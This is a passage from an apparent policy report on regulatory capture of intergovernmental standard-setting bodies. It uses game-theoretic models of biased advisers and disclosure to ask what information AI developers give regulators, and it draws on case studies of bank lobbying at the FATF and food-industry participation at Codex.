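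Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than companies, such as labour unions or activists, can capture regulation. A government that wins a vote in an intergovernmental body under the agreed rules has not captured that body, because states join such bodies to pursue their interests. If a state's delegation is putting forward a company's text, the company is the captor, acting through the state. The Marshall Islands delegation is made up mostly of ship registry staff, which raises that suspicion but does not prove it.

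Governments can also favour an industry for reasons of their own, such as jobs or tax revenue. Moss and Carpenter report that the Minerals Management Service, which many regard as a model case of capture, was under pro-industry pressure from voters and elected legislators as well as from oil companies. Excluding the companies would not have removed the pressure from voters and legislators. Likewise, excluding AI developers from intergovernmental safety bodies would not stop their home governments from protecting them.

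Technical communities have interests too. An organisation that tests AI models would gain work and standing from a rule that made testing compulsory, and it might persuade a body to demand expensive tests that reveal little. Calling this capture stretches the term, because the testers are not subject to the rule. But a researcher would need the same evidence to establish it: a benchmark, a shift away from it, and proof that the testers caused the shift.

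### What a researcher would have to observe

To show that developers had captured the notification standard, a researcher would need its terms of reference, every dated draft and a record of who proposed each change. She should decide how to measure whether the standard serves its purpose before she looks at whose proposals were adopted. She could then identify the changes that reduced the number of timely notices and check who proposed them.

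An investigator would have to consider other explanations for each change that weakened a text. A state may have wanted it anyway, the objection to the original clause may have been correct, or the chair may have accepted a weaker clause to win enough votes for the rest. The case for industry influence would be much stronger if such changes usually passed when developers backed them and failed when only states did. Internal messages showing what the firms were trying to achieve would strengthen it further. The investigator would also need to examine several decisions, because capture requires a consistent or repeated shift and one bad clause can't show that.

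Few cases would meet a strict test for capture. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is probably the former Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of entry to the airline market, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. A body writing its own rules of participation does not need such proof. It can deny developers a right that looks risky, much as courts bar judges from hearing their relatives' cases without requiring proof that they would be unfair.

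Participant counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they fall well short of showing capture. A large industry presence may only mean that the rule affects industry most. Comments often leave the binding text unchanged. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 American federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to that text. Counts of successful amendments are also unreliable, because ten may be trivial while one that exempts commercially sensitive information makes the standard ineffective. A firm with no successful amendments may still have shaped the text if a member state introduced the firm's wording as its own.

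Counts of attempts at influence are good evidence of how companies behave, but they similarly do not establish how far any particular rule moved from the public interest. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often efforts to shape the public debate and ways of getting around existing law, and they regard the pattern as an emergency.

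Capture is hardest to detect when it prevents a standard from being written, because there are no drafts to compare or votes to count. If a voluntary template from developers displaced a mandatory notification standard, a researcher would have to identify the states that had asked for the standard and find out why the body never began work on it.

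## What makes information from an interested party good

A body that keeps developers out to avoid capture also loses facts it needs, and how much it loses depends on the quality of the developers' information. Information quality is how accurate, complete, relevant, timely and checkable information is when it reaches a decision maker. Information can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, and a company with a stake in the decision can affect some of them more easily than others.

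### The parts of quality

Information is accurate if it is true and is presented with no more certainty than the evidence supports. An official who repeated METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic without the confidence interval would be claiming more precision than METR did.

Information is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the decision. Anthropic's public statement in August about its speed-up was accurate but incomplete, because it left out how close the company's private estimate was to two. Selective reporting can mislead far more than that. If a model's score on a test were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 on each run, the average score would be 50, but the best of ten runs would average 91. A developer that reported only its best run would be giving an accurate but misleading figure.

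Whether information is relevant depends on the question. Governments want to know how much faster AI research is going. OpenAI's comparison of the cost of its agents' usage with its researchers' pay shows how heavily the company relies on agents, but not how much faster its research is going, because expensive agents might be doing work of little value.

Timeliness matters more when the facts change quickly. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham used an August figure for the share of Anthropic's research led by AI. That share had been rising so fast that it could have grown a lot by the time of the letter, three months later.

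Information is checkable if someone other than its source can test it. METR could read Anthropic's records, but readers of its redacted report mostly had to trust METR. So the 50 states may have to act on a fact that an evaluator can check but they can't.

A developer takes a risk if it sends false figures that someone may later check. Leaving things out or making untestable claims is safer. Economists have modeled both cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two kinds of game. In the first, which Grossman and Milgrom each introduced in 1981, an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second, which Crawford and Sobel pioneered in 1982, nothing stops the adviser from lying.

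### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact and a decision maker who has to act on what the adviser says about it. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages themselves don't directly affect either party's payoff. The two want slightly different decisions, and the difference between those decisions is the adviser's bias, b.

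The invented notification standard fits this model well. Suppose the body must set a capability threshold y between 0 and 1. The right threshold is m, which the developer knows. The body knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The body wants y to equal m, and its loss is (y − m)². The developer prefers a threshold of m + b, because a higher one covers fewer of its models, and its loss is (y − m − b)². Let b be 0.05.

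If the body believed exact numbers, a developer that knew m was 0.30 would report 0.35 and get what it wanted. The body would anticipate this and subtract 0.05, the developer would then report 0.40, and the body would subtract more, so no exact report can be credible.

Vaguer reports can be credible, because the developer can then exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the developer may say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the body sets the threshold in the middle of the band the developer names. This works if a developer whose m is exactly on the boundary between two bands is indifferent between naming one and the other. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that this condition gives a simple rule linking each cut-off to the two before it. The rule makes every band wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2.

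If the lowest band has width w, three bands fill the range when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.133. The cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467, and the body sets the threshold at 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. The upper cut-off is correct because a developer with m = 0.467 wants 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.300 and 0.733. A fourth band would not fit, since the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

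Without advice, the body would choose 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. When the developer sends one of three messages, none of which states a number, the error is the sum of the cubes of the band widths divided by 12, or 0.016. Advice from a mildly biased developer therefore removes about four-fifths of the error.

The table extends this to other levels of bias, using formulas from *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025). The last column is for a different arrangement, where the body lets the developer choose the threshold, up to a cap.

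| Bias b | Most messages the body can believe | Average squared error with advice | Average squared error if the developer chooses under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

At a bias of 0.25, the second band would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so only one message is left, and it conveys nothing. The same is true of any larger bias. The general result has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair part of the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

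The bands widen in the direction the developer prefers. If it says "low", against its interest, the body knows m to within 0.133. If it says "high", more than half the scale is still possible. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken that stock analysts can credibly deliver bad news about a share, but not good news, when investors cannot see their incentives. A body should therefore give more weight to a developer that argues for a stricter threshold than its rivals want, but should first check whether the stricter rule would hurt those rivals more than the developer.

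The developer also loses from not being believed. Its average loss with three messages is 0.018, but if it could prove the true value of m, its loss would be 0.0025. So before a developer knows its test results, it should want a way to make them checkable, which gives companies their own reason to let in outside evaluators.

The last column counts against the view that companies should advise but never decide. Wolitzky reports that if the bias b is under 0.5, the decision maker does best by letting the adviser choose anything up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.05, the developer would pick its own threshold up to a ceiling of 0.95, and the average squared error would be about a seventh of what it is with advice alone. The body would benefit from everything the developer knows, but most thresholds would be 0.05 too high.

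But in the model, a threshold that is too high is no worse than one that is too low by the same amount. For a safety rule, the first mistake might do far more harm. The body would also have to know b to set the ceiling, and keep its promise not to overrule the developer. Still, the result suggests leaving firms some discretion over details where their interests are close to the public's, such as the format of a test report.

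Nobody has measured b for a frontier developer, so these numbers are only illustrative. People may also be more honest than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports an experiment in which senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory predicts, although average payoffs were still close to its predictions. It is uncertain whether a company with lawyers and a public affairs team would be as candid as people in a laboratory.

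A body can also get more out of a biased adviser by asking it to compare options. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer learns nothing by asking how good they are, because the seller will always praise them. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and answering that question raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A body with time to develop only one test might likewise ask a developer which of two tests is harder to game. The answer is credible only if the developer does not mind which test the body picks. Wolitzky doubts that such results hold once the adviser has even a slight preference between the options, and a developer probably has one, because it usually knows which test its models would pass.

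A developer's honesty can also depend on its audience. A developer may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. If it speaks to them separately, it can slant what it tells each. Wolitzky notes that when an adviser is biased in opposite directions towards two audiences, speaking to both at once can make honesty its best option. A body might therefore learn more from what a developer tells investors and the public together than from what it tells officials in a closed meeting, at least about how capable its models are.

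### Consulting several rival developers

Asking more than one company can help correct for bias if the companies have opposite biases. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never beneficial if they are biased in the same direction, and always beneficial if their biases are opposite. Experts with opposite biases still do not reveal everything, but they may do so in a longer debate where one can rebut the other.

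If two developers both want a higher notification threshold, and one claims that the threshold should be high, the other's agreement adds little, because the second developer would have the same reason to agree if the claim were false. This is true even if the two are commercial rivals.

Developers' interests differ on some questions. The leading company and its closest competitors may disagree about how long a company should have to wait before using a much stronger model. A company that releases downloadable models and one that sells access through its own servers would probably disagree about a duty to keep user logs. The value of consulting several developers therefore depends on the clause, and the body has to work out what each company's interests are before it relies on their agreement.

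Trade associations make it harder for an intergovernmental body to learn where developers disagree, because members settle their differences before the association submits its comment. The body could ask each company for separate written answers before it accepts a joint one. Where developers all share a bias, the body needs information from groups with opposing interests, such as testing organisations, which gain from stricter testing, or businesses that would be harmed by a failure.

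The result about shared bias also assumes that each expert knows the same fact. Each developer knows its own models best, so a second one brings test results and incident records that the first does not have. That is a good reason to collect data from several developers even when they all want the same rule, but their agreement on a conclusion is still weak evidence for it.

Later work qualifies the advice to look for opposite biases. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires the results to hold up when advisers may observe the facts imperfectly. He finds that several advisers still reveal only part of what they know, and that the best ones to consult have small and opposite biases. A body would therefore not necessarily gain by pairing an extreme opponent of AI with an extreme enthusiast.

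*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches a different conclusion for a decision maker who can only choose between two proposals. In that setting, a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. Small delegations without technical staff may be closer to this case, since they often choose between texts that others have written. A body with its own scientists can combine what several advisers tell it, so it seems better off seeking advisers with opposite biases.

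Wolitzky also describes a way to get honest advice even from biased advisers. The decision maker believes two advisers if they agree and does something both dislike if they disagree. A body might threaten to impose a very strict threshold whenever two developers' accounts conflict. Wolitzky thinks such schemes are not very robust. An honest mistake by one company would get both punished, and companies that expected the threat could agree on a story beforehand.

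Another approach is to divide a question among advisers. Wolitzky reports a result by Battaglini that two advisers with different biases can together reveal everything if each reports only on the part of the question in which it has no stake. The body could ask the company that sells access through its servers about rules for downloadable models, and ask the company that releases downloadable models about logging. But each would know less about its rival's business than the rival does, and might want to burden it with expensive rules.

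### Claims that a body can check

Developers are likely to provide better information when they can withhold results but not falsify them, for example because an auditor certifies whatever they submit. Grossman and Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a sceptical audience can then get an interested party to disclose nearly everything.

Suppose each developer has a certified safety score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each wants the body to think its score is high. If the body assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would disclose. The silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. The body doesn't have to force anyone to disclose, as long as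 it treats silence as a sign of a low score.

The argument requires the body to know that the developer has a result to disclose, since a silent company may not have run the test. If half of all developers have run it and nobody can tell which, the unravelling stops early. Developers with scores below about 41 stay silent, and the body can assume no worse than 41 of them, because that is the true average among silent developers, including the untested ones. If 90 percent have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. A body could reduce this problem with little effort by asking developers to register safety tests before running them, since a missing result would then be conspicuous.

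The argument also fails if disclosure would harm the developer in ways unrelated to the score. Anthropic says it redacted material because the material could help rivals. That may well be true, and as long as it might be, silence is consistent with good results as well as bad ones. A secure reading room, or an evaluator that reports only a conclusion, reduces the harm from disclosure and so makes silence more suspicious.

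Another condition is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Jiang describes work by Gigler on managers who want to show good news to investors and bad news to competitors, and so disclose ranges instead of exact figures. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because a high score on a test of research ability attracts customers and staff but also alarms governments. A statement such as "significantly faster, but less than twice as fast" is the kind of range Gigler's theory predicts, although a company might also give a range because it is unsure of the exact figure.

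Certification may cover the figures a developer submits but not how it chose them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has lower projected lifetime costs. The chart may be correct, but the buyer should wonder which comparisons the salesman left out. AI developers often choose which tests to run as well as which results to report, so a body needs its own list of tests and should ask for every score on it.

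Scepticism is also hard for an intergovernmental body to act on. A buyer who distrusts a silent seller can refuse to buy, but a body of 50 states has to agree to treat silence as bad news, and the developer's home government may object. If the body does nothing when evidence is lacking, the developer gets what it wants by staying silent. Unravelling works only if silence leaves the developer worse off, for instance if the standard presumes that a model is above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. Some governments can penalise silence by legally requiring companies to answer.

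### Who brings evidence to regulators

The models predict how a biased adviser will behave, but they do not show what companies actually send. The best data on AI come from public comments to American agencies. Tran and colleagues found that companies cite fewer sources than most other commenters, which bears on the debate about information capture. They searched the federal government's official record of proposed rules for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept the 40, from ten agencies, that were strongly about AI and had led to some government response.

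The proposals had received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 on a standard measure that penalises both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. They then estimated how citations varied with the type of commenter, controlling for comment length and for differences between organisations and between proposals.

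More than half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, including news articles and company pages, and about a fifth were to research articles. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Businesses cited research articles 83 percent less often than websites, and universities cited research at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited no more research than companies did, but they cited over three times as many legal sources.

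The researchers found no reliable difference between how much companies and other organisations cited their own work, though they had expected companies to do so more. Of the organisations whose self-citation they measured, 38, or 5 percent, made 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Of companies' citations to their own research, 64 percent were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

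A citation gives readers something to look up, but it does not show that the claim is accurate or that the source supports it, and the study did not examine either question. It also could not measure whether any citation changed a regulator's mind, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation. The business group includes companies of every kind, so the averages may be a poor guide to the handful of frontier developers.

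Citation counts also understate the value of evidence that only developers can give, such as unpublished test results, which have no reference to cite. A short company comment reporting such a result would score badly in this study but might still be the most useful document in the file, if an official could check it. The study's results are more worrying for company claims about public matters, such as the economic effects of a rule, where commenters could have cited existing sources.

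Older research suggests that companies do not need many citations to get results. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that in what appears to be the same study, 57 percent of comments came from business and 6 percent from public interest groups.

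Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms dominated both the detailed comments and the informal meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

None of these studies shows that the influence made the rules worse, since businesses may have had better data. The Yackee study ended in 2001, long before any agency considered rules for frontier AI, and the officials it covers, unlike those of an intergovernmental body, have to answer the comments they receive.

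## Consulted but not seated: banks at the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can ignore the comments banks send it, although banks carry out most of its rules. A bank that wants a different rule has to persuade governments.

### How the FATF makes a rule

The FATF (2026) lists 38 countries and territories as members, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Nine regional bodies extend its network to more than 200 jurisdictions. Its standards are 40 numbered Recommendations, many with an interpretive note that gives the details.

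A working group of government delegations usually drafts a change, and the plenary, the meeting of all members, then adopts it by consensus. A few determined delegations can hold up a draft, so a bank that dislikes it may not need to win over a majority.

The FATF enforces its Recommendations, which are not a treaty, mainly through mutual evaluation. Assessors from other countries examine a member's laws and how well they work, the plenary adopts the report, and the country gets a list of actions to complete within three years. The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them. At the three-day plenary in June 2026, members adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye, added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list, removed Algeria and Namibia, and amended one Recommendation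 (FATF, 2026). Governments that want a good evaluation write the Recommendations into national law, so banks have good reason to care about the wording.

### Where the banks come in

The most open route is a public consultation. The FATF publishes a draft with an explanatory memorandum and a list of questions, and anyone may reply. Respondents can propose new wording directly in the draft, but they cannot attend the debate in which delegations decide what to do with their proposals.

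Firms can argue their case in person at the Private Sector Collaborative Forum. The 2025 forum, held in Mumbai from 25 to 27 March, brought together more than 200 people from governments, banking groups, payment start-ups, civil society and "gatekeeper" professions (FATF, 2025). They spent a full day on payment transparency while a consultation on it was still open. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, told them that public authorities and the private sector "play on the same team". That is a fair description of catching criminals, but less so of deciding how much banks should spend on catching them.

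The least visible route is an invitation to help with guidance, the documents that explain how to apply a standard. In June 2025, the U.S. Treasury announced that the FATF would set up a working group with the private sector to get feedback on its payments guidance (*Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*). A year later, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, described itself as one of the private sector partners working with the FATF to shape that guidance (*Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation*, 2026). In the memorandum that accompanied the draft, the FATF wrote only that it had developed the text, without mentioning any partners. A partner that can influence the text before publication has something close to a place in a drafting group, although the text interprets a standard rather than setting one.

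Under the terms of its *Public Consultation on Recommendation 16 on Payment Transparency* (2024), the FATF passes comments to member delegations unless the respondent objects, but shares them with third parties only with the respondent's consent. Delegates can therefore usually read what a bank asked for, while charities, rival firms and researchers need the bank's permission.

### The payments rule, from draft to guidance

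Recommendation 16 specifies what information banks must pass along about the sender and recipient of a payment. Investigators use this information to trace money, and banks use it to check names against sanctions lists.

The FATF published its first proposed revision of Recommendation 16, its rule on payment transparency, on 26 February 2024, with 18 questions for respondents to answer by 3 May. It wanted to adapt the rule to new kinds of payment firm under the principle of "same activity, same risk, same rules". It published a second draft on 24 February 2025 in its *Second Public Consultation on Recommendation 16 on Payment Transparency* (2025), with a memorandum on how it had taken the first round of responses into account. According to Vixio's trade press article *FATF Revises Payment Transparency Proposals Following Industry Consultation* (2025), the second draft reflected many of industry's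 concerns.

| Issue | First draft, February 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchases | Information on the buyer's and the merchant's banks required for purchases | The same information available on request |
| Checks on the recipient | The recipient's bank checks whether the recipient's details match the payment message | It checks only the name and account number, before or after the payment |
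| Date of birth | Required for sender and recipient | Required for the sender only |
| Cash withdrawals by card | No longer exempt, subject to conditions | Separate rules for cross-border withdrawals |
| Instant payments | No exemption | No exemption, because the FATF considered the risks different from those of cards |

Respondents had argued that recipients and their banks would be reluctant to share dates of birth, and that some data protection laws might forbid it. The FATF moved towards recipient checks like those Britain and the European Union already had, in which a bank confirms that the name matches the account number.

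Banks asked for further changes in the second round of consultation. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), the lobby group that had earlier pressed the Basel Committee to trust banks' own risk models, replied on 18 April 2025. IIF (2025) acknowledged that the FATF had adopted many of its earlier recommendations, but still expected costs to be much higher than the FATF anticipated. It asked the FATF to extend the card exemption to comparable payments made without cards, change the rules on cash withdrawals, keep the 2030 start date flexible, and require banks to send less data.

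The plenary adopted the standard in June 2025 without extending the card exemption. The FATF (2025) reported more than 300 responses over the two rounds. The new rule standardises the information (name, address and date of birth) that must accompany payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals in different countries. Banks must also use tools that protect against fraud and error, such as checks on the recipient's account details. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements. The changes take effect by the end of 2030, and in October 2025 the FATF published the method evaluators will use to judge compliance.

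The consultation on the guidance opened in June 2026, with 13 questions. The FATF (2026) stated that the guidance would not change anyone's obligations, but banks still treated its wording as important. The Wolfsberg Group proposed a paragraph under which countries would put the requirements into law by the end of 2030, while full compliance "may be achieved in phases". That would make the deadline for complying closer to a deadline for legislating. The group proposed this because banks depend on others, such as card networks and payment system operators, to carry the extra data.

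### Was it capture?

Banks clearly influenced the standard, but this was capture only if they moved it away from the public interest. When the FATF adopted the standard, it said the standard should give a clearer picture of who is sending and receiving money, and that aim is a usable benchmark for the public interest.

The FATF's decision to leave out the recipient's date of birth is weak evidence that it gave in to pressure. The omission makes it harder to tell apart two people with the same name, which matters for sanctions screening. But the objection concerned other people's privacy as well as banks' costs, and a rule that broke data protection law in some countries would have been hard to apply. The FATF might well have made the same change if it had known the same facts and faced no pressure.

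It is hard to tell who caused the change on recipient checks. Britain and many EU countries are FATF members, and their governments had their own reasons to prefer a standard that matched systems they already had. Their delegations might have asked for it even if no bank had written in.

The change on cards is a better candidate. The FATF had proposed the extra information to stop people misusing the exemption, for instance by disguising a transfer between two individuals as a purchase. Software can look for suspicious patterns if the information travels with every payment, but if it is available only on request, somebody has to become suspicious first. The concession may still be sensible, because card purchases are numerous and most are harmless. Judging it would require an estimate of how many disguised transfers investigators will now miss, which the FATF did not give when it announced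 the standard.

The exemption also puts card purchases from foreign shops under lighter rules than the same purchases made by instant bank transfer, which is hard to reconcile with "same activity, same risk, same rules". Card networks gain if this difference makes instant payments more expensive. It is unknown whether they asked for the exemption, because the FATF did not publish the replies.

The Task Force refused banks an exemption for instant payments and ended the existing one for card withdrawals, which is evidence against capture. The final standard also requires more of banks than the old one did. Even if industry weakened the card rule for its own benefit, that would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public is probably still better off with the new standard than without it.

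### Company ownership

Recommendation 24 covers information about a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Criminals can hide behind companies whose official records name only another company or a hired director.

The FATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24*, a consultation paper with responses due by 20 August 2021, asked 16 questions of companies, banks, non-profits and professions such as lawyers. The FATF particularly wanted to hear from companies, which would bear many of the costs. One question was how to reduce the burden on low-risk companies without creating loopholes for criminals. Others covered the advantages and disadvantages of an official ownership register, and what could replace one.

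A draft later that year required a public body to hold ownership information, or an "alternative mechanism" to provide it. Transparency groups disliked the alternative. Open Ownership (2021), which helps governments set up ownership registers, wanted the FATF to make central registers compulsory and to give banks and foreign authorities access to them. If the FATF kept the alternative, the group wanted it to require a specific, dedicated mechanism with direct access to the data.

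The standard that members adopted in March 2022 still let countries choose an alternative to compulsory registers, but only if they had a specific mechanism that gave authorities efficient access to ownership information. This was a partial gain for transparency groups, which had wanted compulsory registers. They had also welcomed the draft's ban on new bearer shares, which hide ownership well because they belong to whoever holds the certificate.

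The consultation did not introduce the idea of an alternative mechanism, because the FATF had already asked about alternatives to registers in its first paper, before it had any replies. Companies could have lobbied their own governments earlier, and some governments may have wanted to avoid building a register.

Banks and lawyers probably wanted different things. Banks have to find out who owns their corporate customers, and a reliable register would make that cheaper, but it could take business from lawyers who set up companies for clients who value secrecy. The consultation paper contained the same promise not to share information with third parties, so the two groups' demands are public only where they published them themselves. Outsiders cannot tell from the FATF's file whether the groups disagreed, which would have made their advice more useful to delegations, or asked for the same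 thing.

Later events in the United States mattered more than this wording. From January 2024, a federal law required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to the Treasury. That March, the FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). A year later, the Treasury exempted domestic companies. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) that the exemptions had left gaps in ownership information. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) that the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August.

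FATF assessors visited the United States in March 2026, after the exemption began. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that their evaluation, published on 1 December, rated the country "low" on ownership transparency and placed it under enhanced follow-up. This rating is not on the same scale as the 2024 one, which graded the law rather than results. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the evaluation also criticised how the country regulates professionals outside finance.

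The American case shows that even when firms have no vote, a government can agree to a rule in the plenary and then exempt its own companies from most of it. Mutual evaluation can make the exemption public but cannot reverse it.

### What the FATF learned from banks

Banks' replies are full of operational detail that few officials would know. The draft payments guidance dealt with virtual account numbers, which a company can give its customers so that their payments all arrive in one master account. Under the draft, the issuer of these numbers should ensure that invoices or payment instructions show who really owns the account. The Wolfsberg Group pointed out that the issuer is often a client of the bank holding the master account, and that the bank has no contract with the people who receive the numbers. A supervisor could therefore have penalised banks for not doing something they had no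 power to do.

The group also corrected the draft's statement that German banks had to record every virtual account number they issue to certain financial firms, noting that this applied only in some cases. An official can verify that by reading German law, but claims about cost are much harder to check. The group's covering letter warns repeatedly of cost and friction but gives no figures.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents more than 150 banks and other financial firms, added in its reply that when a bank collects money from a customer's account at someone else's request, the bank that debits the account may not have the payee's details. AFME (2026) warned banks against relying on AI tools to infer missing customer information, since banks further along the chain would then screen payments using guesses.

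AFME and the Wolfsberg Group both asked for more realistic transition arrangements and a lighter duty to find companies' identification codes, among other changes. Both groups represent banks, and the changes would save their members work, so their agreement adds little to the case for these requests.

Banks sometimes argue against looser rules. The payments standard lets countries waive some information for small payments, and AFME objected that the draft guidance seemed to encourage this. It argued that sanctions apply to payments of any size and that banks need the information to screen them. This advice is partly in the banks' own interest, because a bank that lets a forbidden payment through because the name was missing can still be penalised.

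Similarly, the Wolfsberg Group wanted firmer language about the role of card networks, which are not subject to the rule. Such language would shift some responsibility from banks to other companies. A body would want to hear from the card networks, which have the opposite interest, before acting on such advice.

Information from banks did not always reach the FATF before it adopted a standard, when it would have been more useful. A year after adopting the standard in June 2025, the FATF was still asking how feasible it was for banks to verify a customer's address from independent sources. AFME answered that banks generally rely on what they verified when the customer joined and on later reviews, and do not check the address again for each payment.

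### The harms it learned of late

Consultation worked less well for people who were neither banks nor governments. Some of the worst side effects of FATF standards come from "de-risking", in which banks drop whole classes of customers to avoid checking them.

Suppose a charity's account earns a bank 500 dollars a year, and checking its payments to a war zone costs 400. If there is one chance in 10,000 each year that a payment reaches an armed group and the bank is fined 5 million dollars, the expected fine is 500 dollars a year. The bank therefore expects to lose 400 dollars a year on a customer who is almost certainly honest, so it closes the account. If it makes the same calculation for every charity working in that country, it closes all their accounts.

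The bank has no strong reason to tell the FATF about this, because its own problem is solved. The charity has a reason, but it may never hear of a technical consultation on payment messages. In both rounds of consultation on Recommendation 16, the FATF invited views from everyone, and "in particular from the payment industry".

The FATF eventually heard about these problems. Participants in Mumbai discussed how charities could keep access to banking, and firms there asked for a faster move to rules that match checks to the real risk. The U.S. Treasury reported that in June 2025 members changed the FATF's procedures to better deal with governments that misuse its standards to disrupt non-profits. Banks could not have been expected to raise that harm, because it comes from states.

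The FATF took longer to make another correction. The UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in December 2022, but the FATF did not add an exemption to its own standard on terrorist sanctions, Recommendation 6, until its June 2026 meeting. At the same meeting, it admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer. This gives people without bank accounts somewhat better representation, though only through officials.

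Banks now use the exclusion of poor customers as an argument for lighter rules. The Wolfsberg Group praised a passage in the draft guidance warning that enforcement beyond what Recommendation 16 requires could shut people out of the financial system, and it cited the same risk to argue for phased deadlines. The argument may be right, but lighter rules would also benefit the banks. AFME, whose members are leading European and global banks, told the FATF that the guidance had enough examples for countries with weaker institutions. Banks and charities in those countries are better placed to judge whether it does.

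Governments also do not know how much crime the standards prevent. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime includes banks, authorities, technology firms and civil society groups. Its *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at its October 2026 summit noted that firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance, while nobody measures how much crime this prevents. Without that measurement, the FATF cannot weigh the benefits of a concession to banks against the crime it would allow, or the crime a stricter rule would prevent against the customers it would exclude.

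### What outsiders cannot measure

Independent researchers have little information about the payments revision, and most of it comes from the FATF, member governments, the trade press and the lobby groups that took part. All of these except the trade press had a stake in the outcome, and the lobby groups that publish their letters are probably those with the least to hide.

The studies of American rules by Yackee and Yackee and by Tran and colleagues relied on public files of comments. Nobody outside the member governments and the secretariat can repeat those studies for the FATF. When it adopted the payments standard, the FATF named the types of organisation that sent the 300 responses, but did not say how many came from each. A researcher can compare the 2024 and 2025 drafts line by line, but cannot see how many banks asked for a given change, whether anyone opposed it, or whether charities'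 requests failed more often than banks'. The FATF's memorandum explains how it used the responses, but readers cannot check that account against them.

Some secrecy is sensible. A bank that explains how criminals get around its checks would not want criminals to read the explanation, and it might leave out the most useful part if it expected publication. That reason does not apply to a request for a later deadline or a narrower duty. A bank could make such requests in a separate document, which the FATF could publish.

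## Observers in the room: the food industry at Codex Alimentarius

Food companies' trade associations may attend and speak at Codex meetings while governments debate a draft, which banks cannot do at the FATF. Codex also publishes its drafts, participant lists and many of the written comments, so outsiders can compare what industry asked for with what it got.

### How Codex makes a standard

Codex has 189 members: 188 countries and the European Union. Each country has one vote, and the EU can cast its member states' votes as a block. FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) sets out eight steps for a new standard. The Commission, where all members meet, approves the project (step 1). The secretariat arranges a draft (step 2), members and observers comment on it (step 3), and a specialised committee revises it (step 4). The Commission can then adopt the text as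 a draft standard (step 5), which goes through a second round of comments and revision (steps 6 and 7) before final adoption (step 8). The secretariat asks everyone it consults how the draft might affect their economic interests, so trade associations can raise concerns about cost as part of the procedure.

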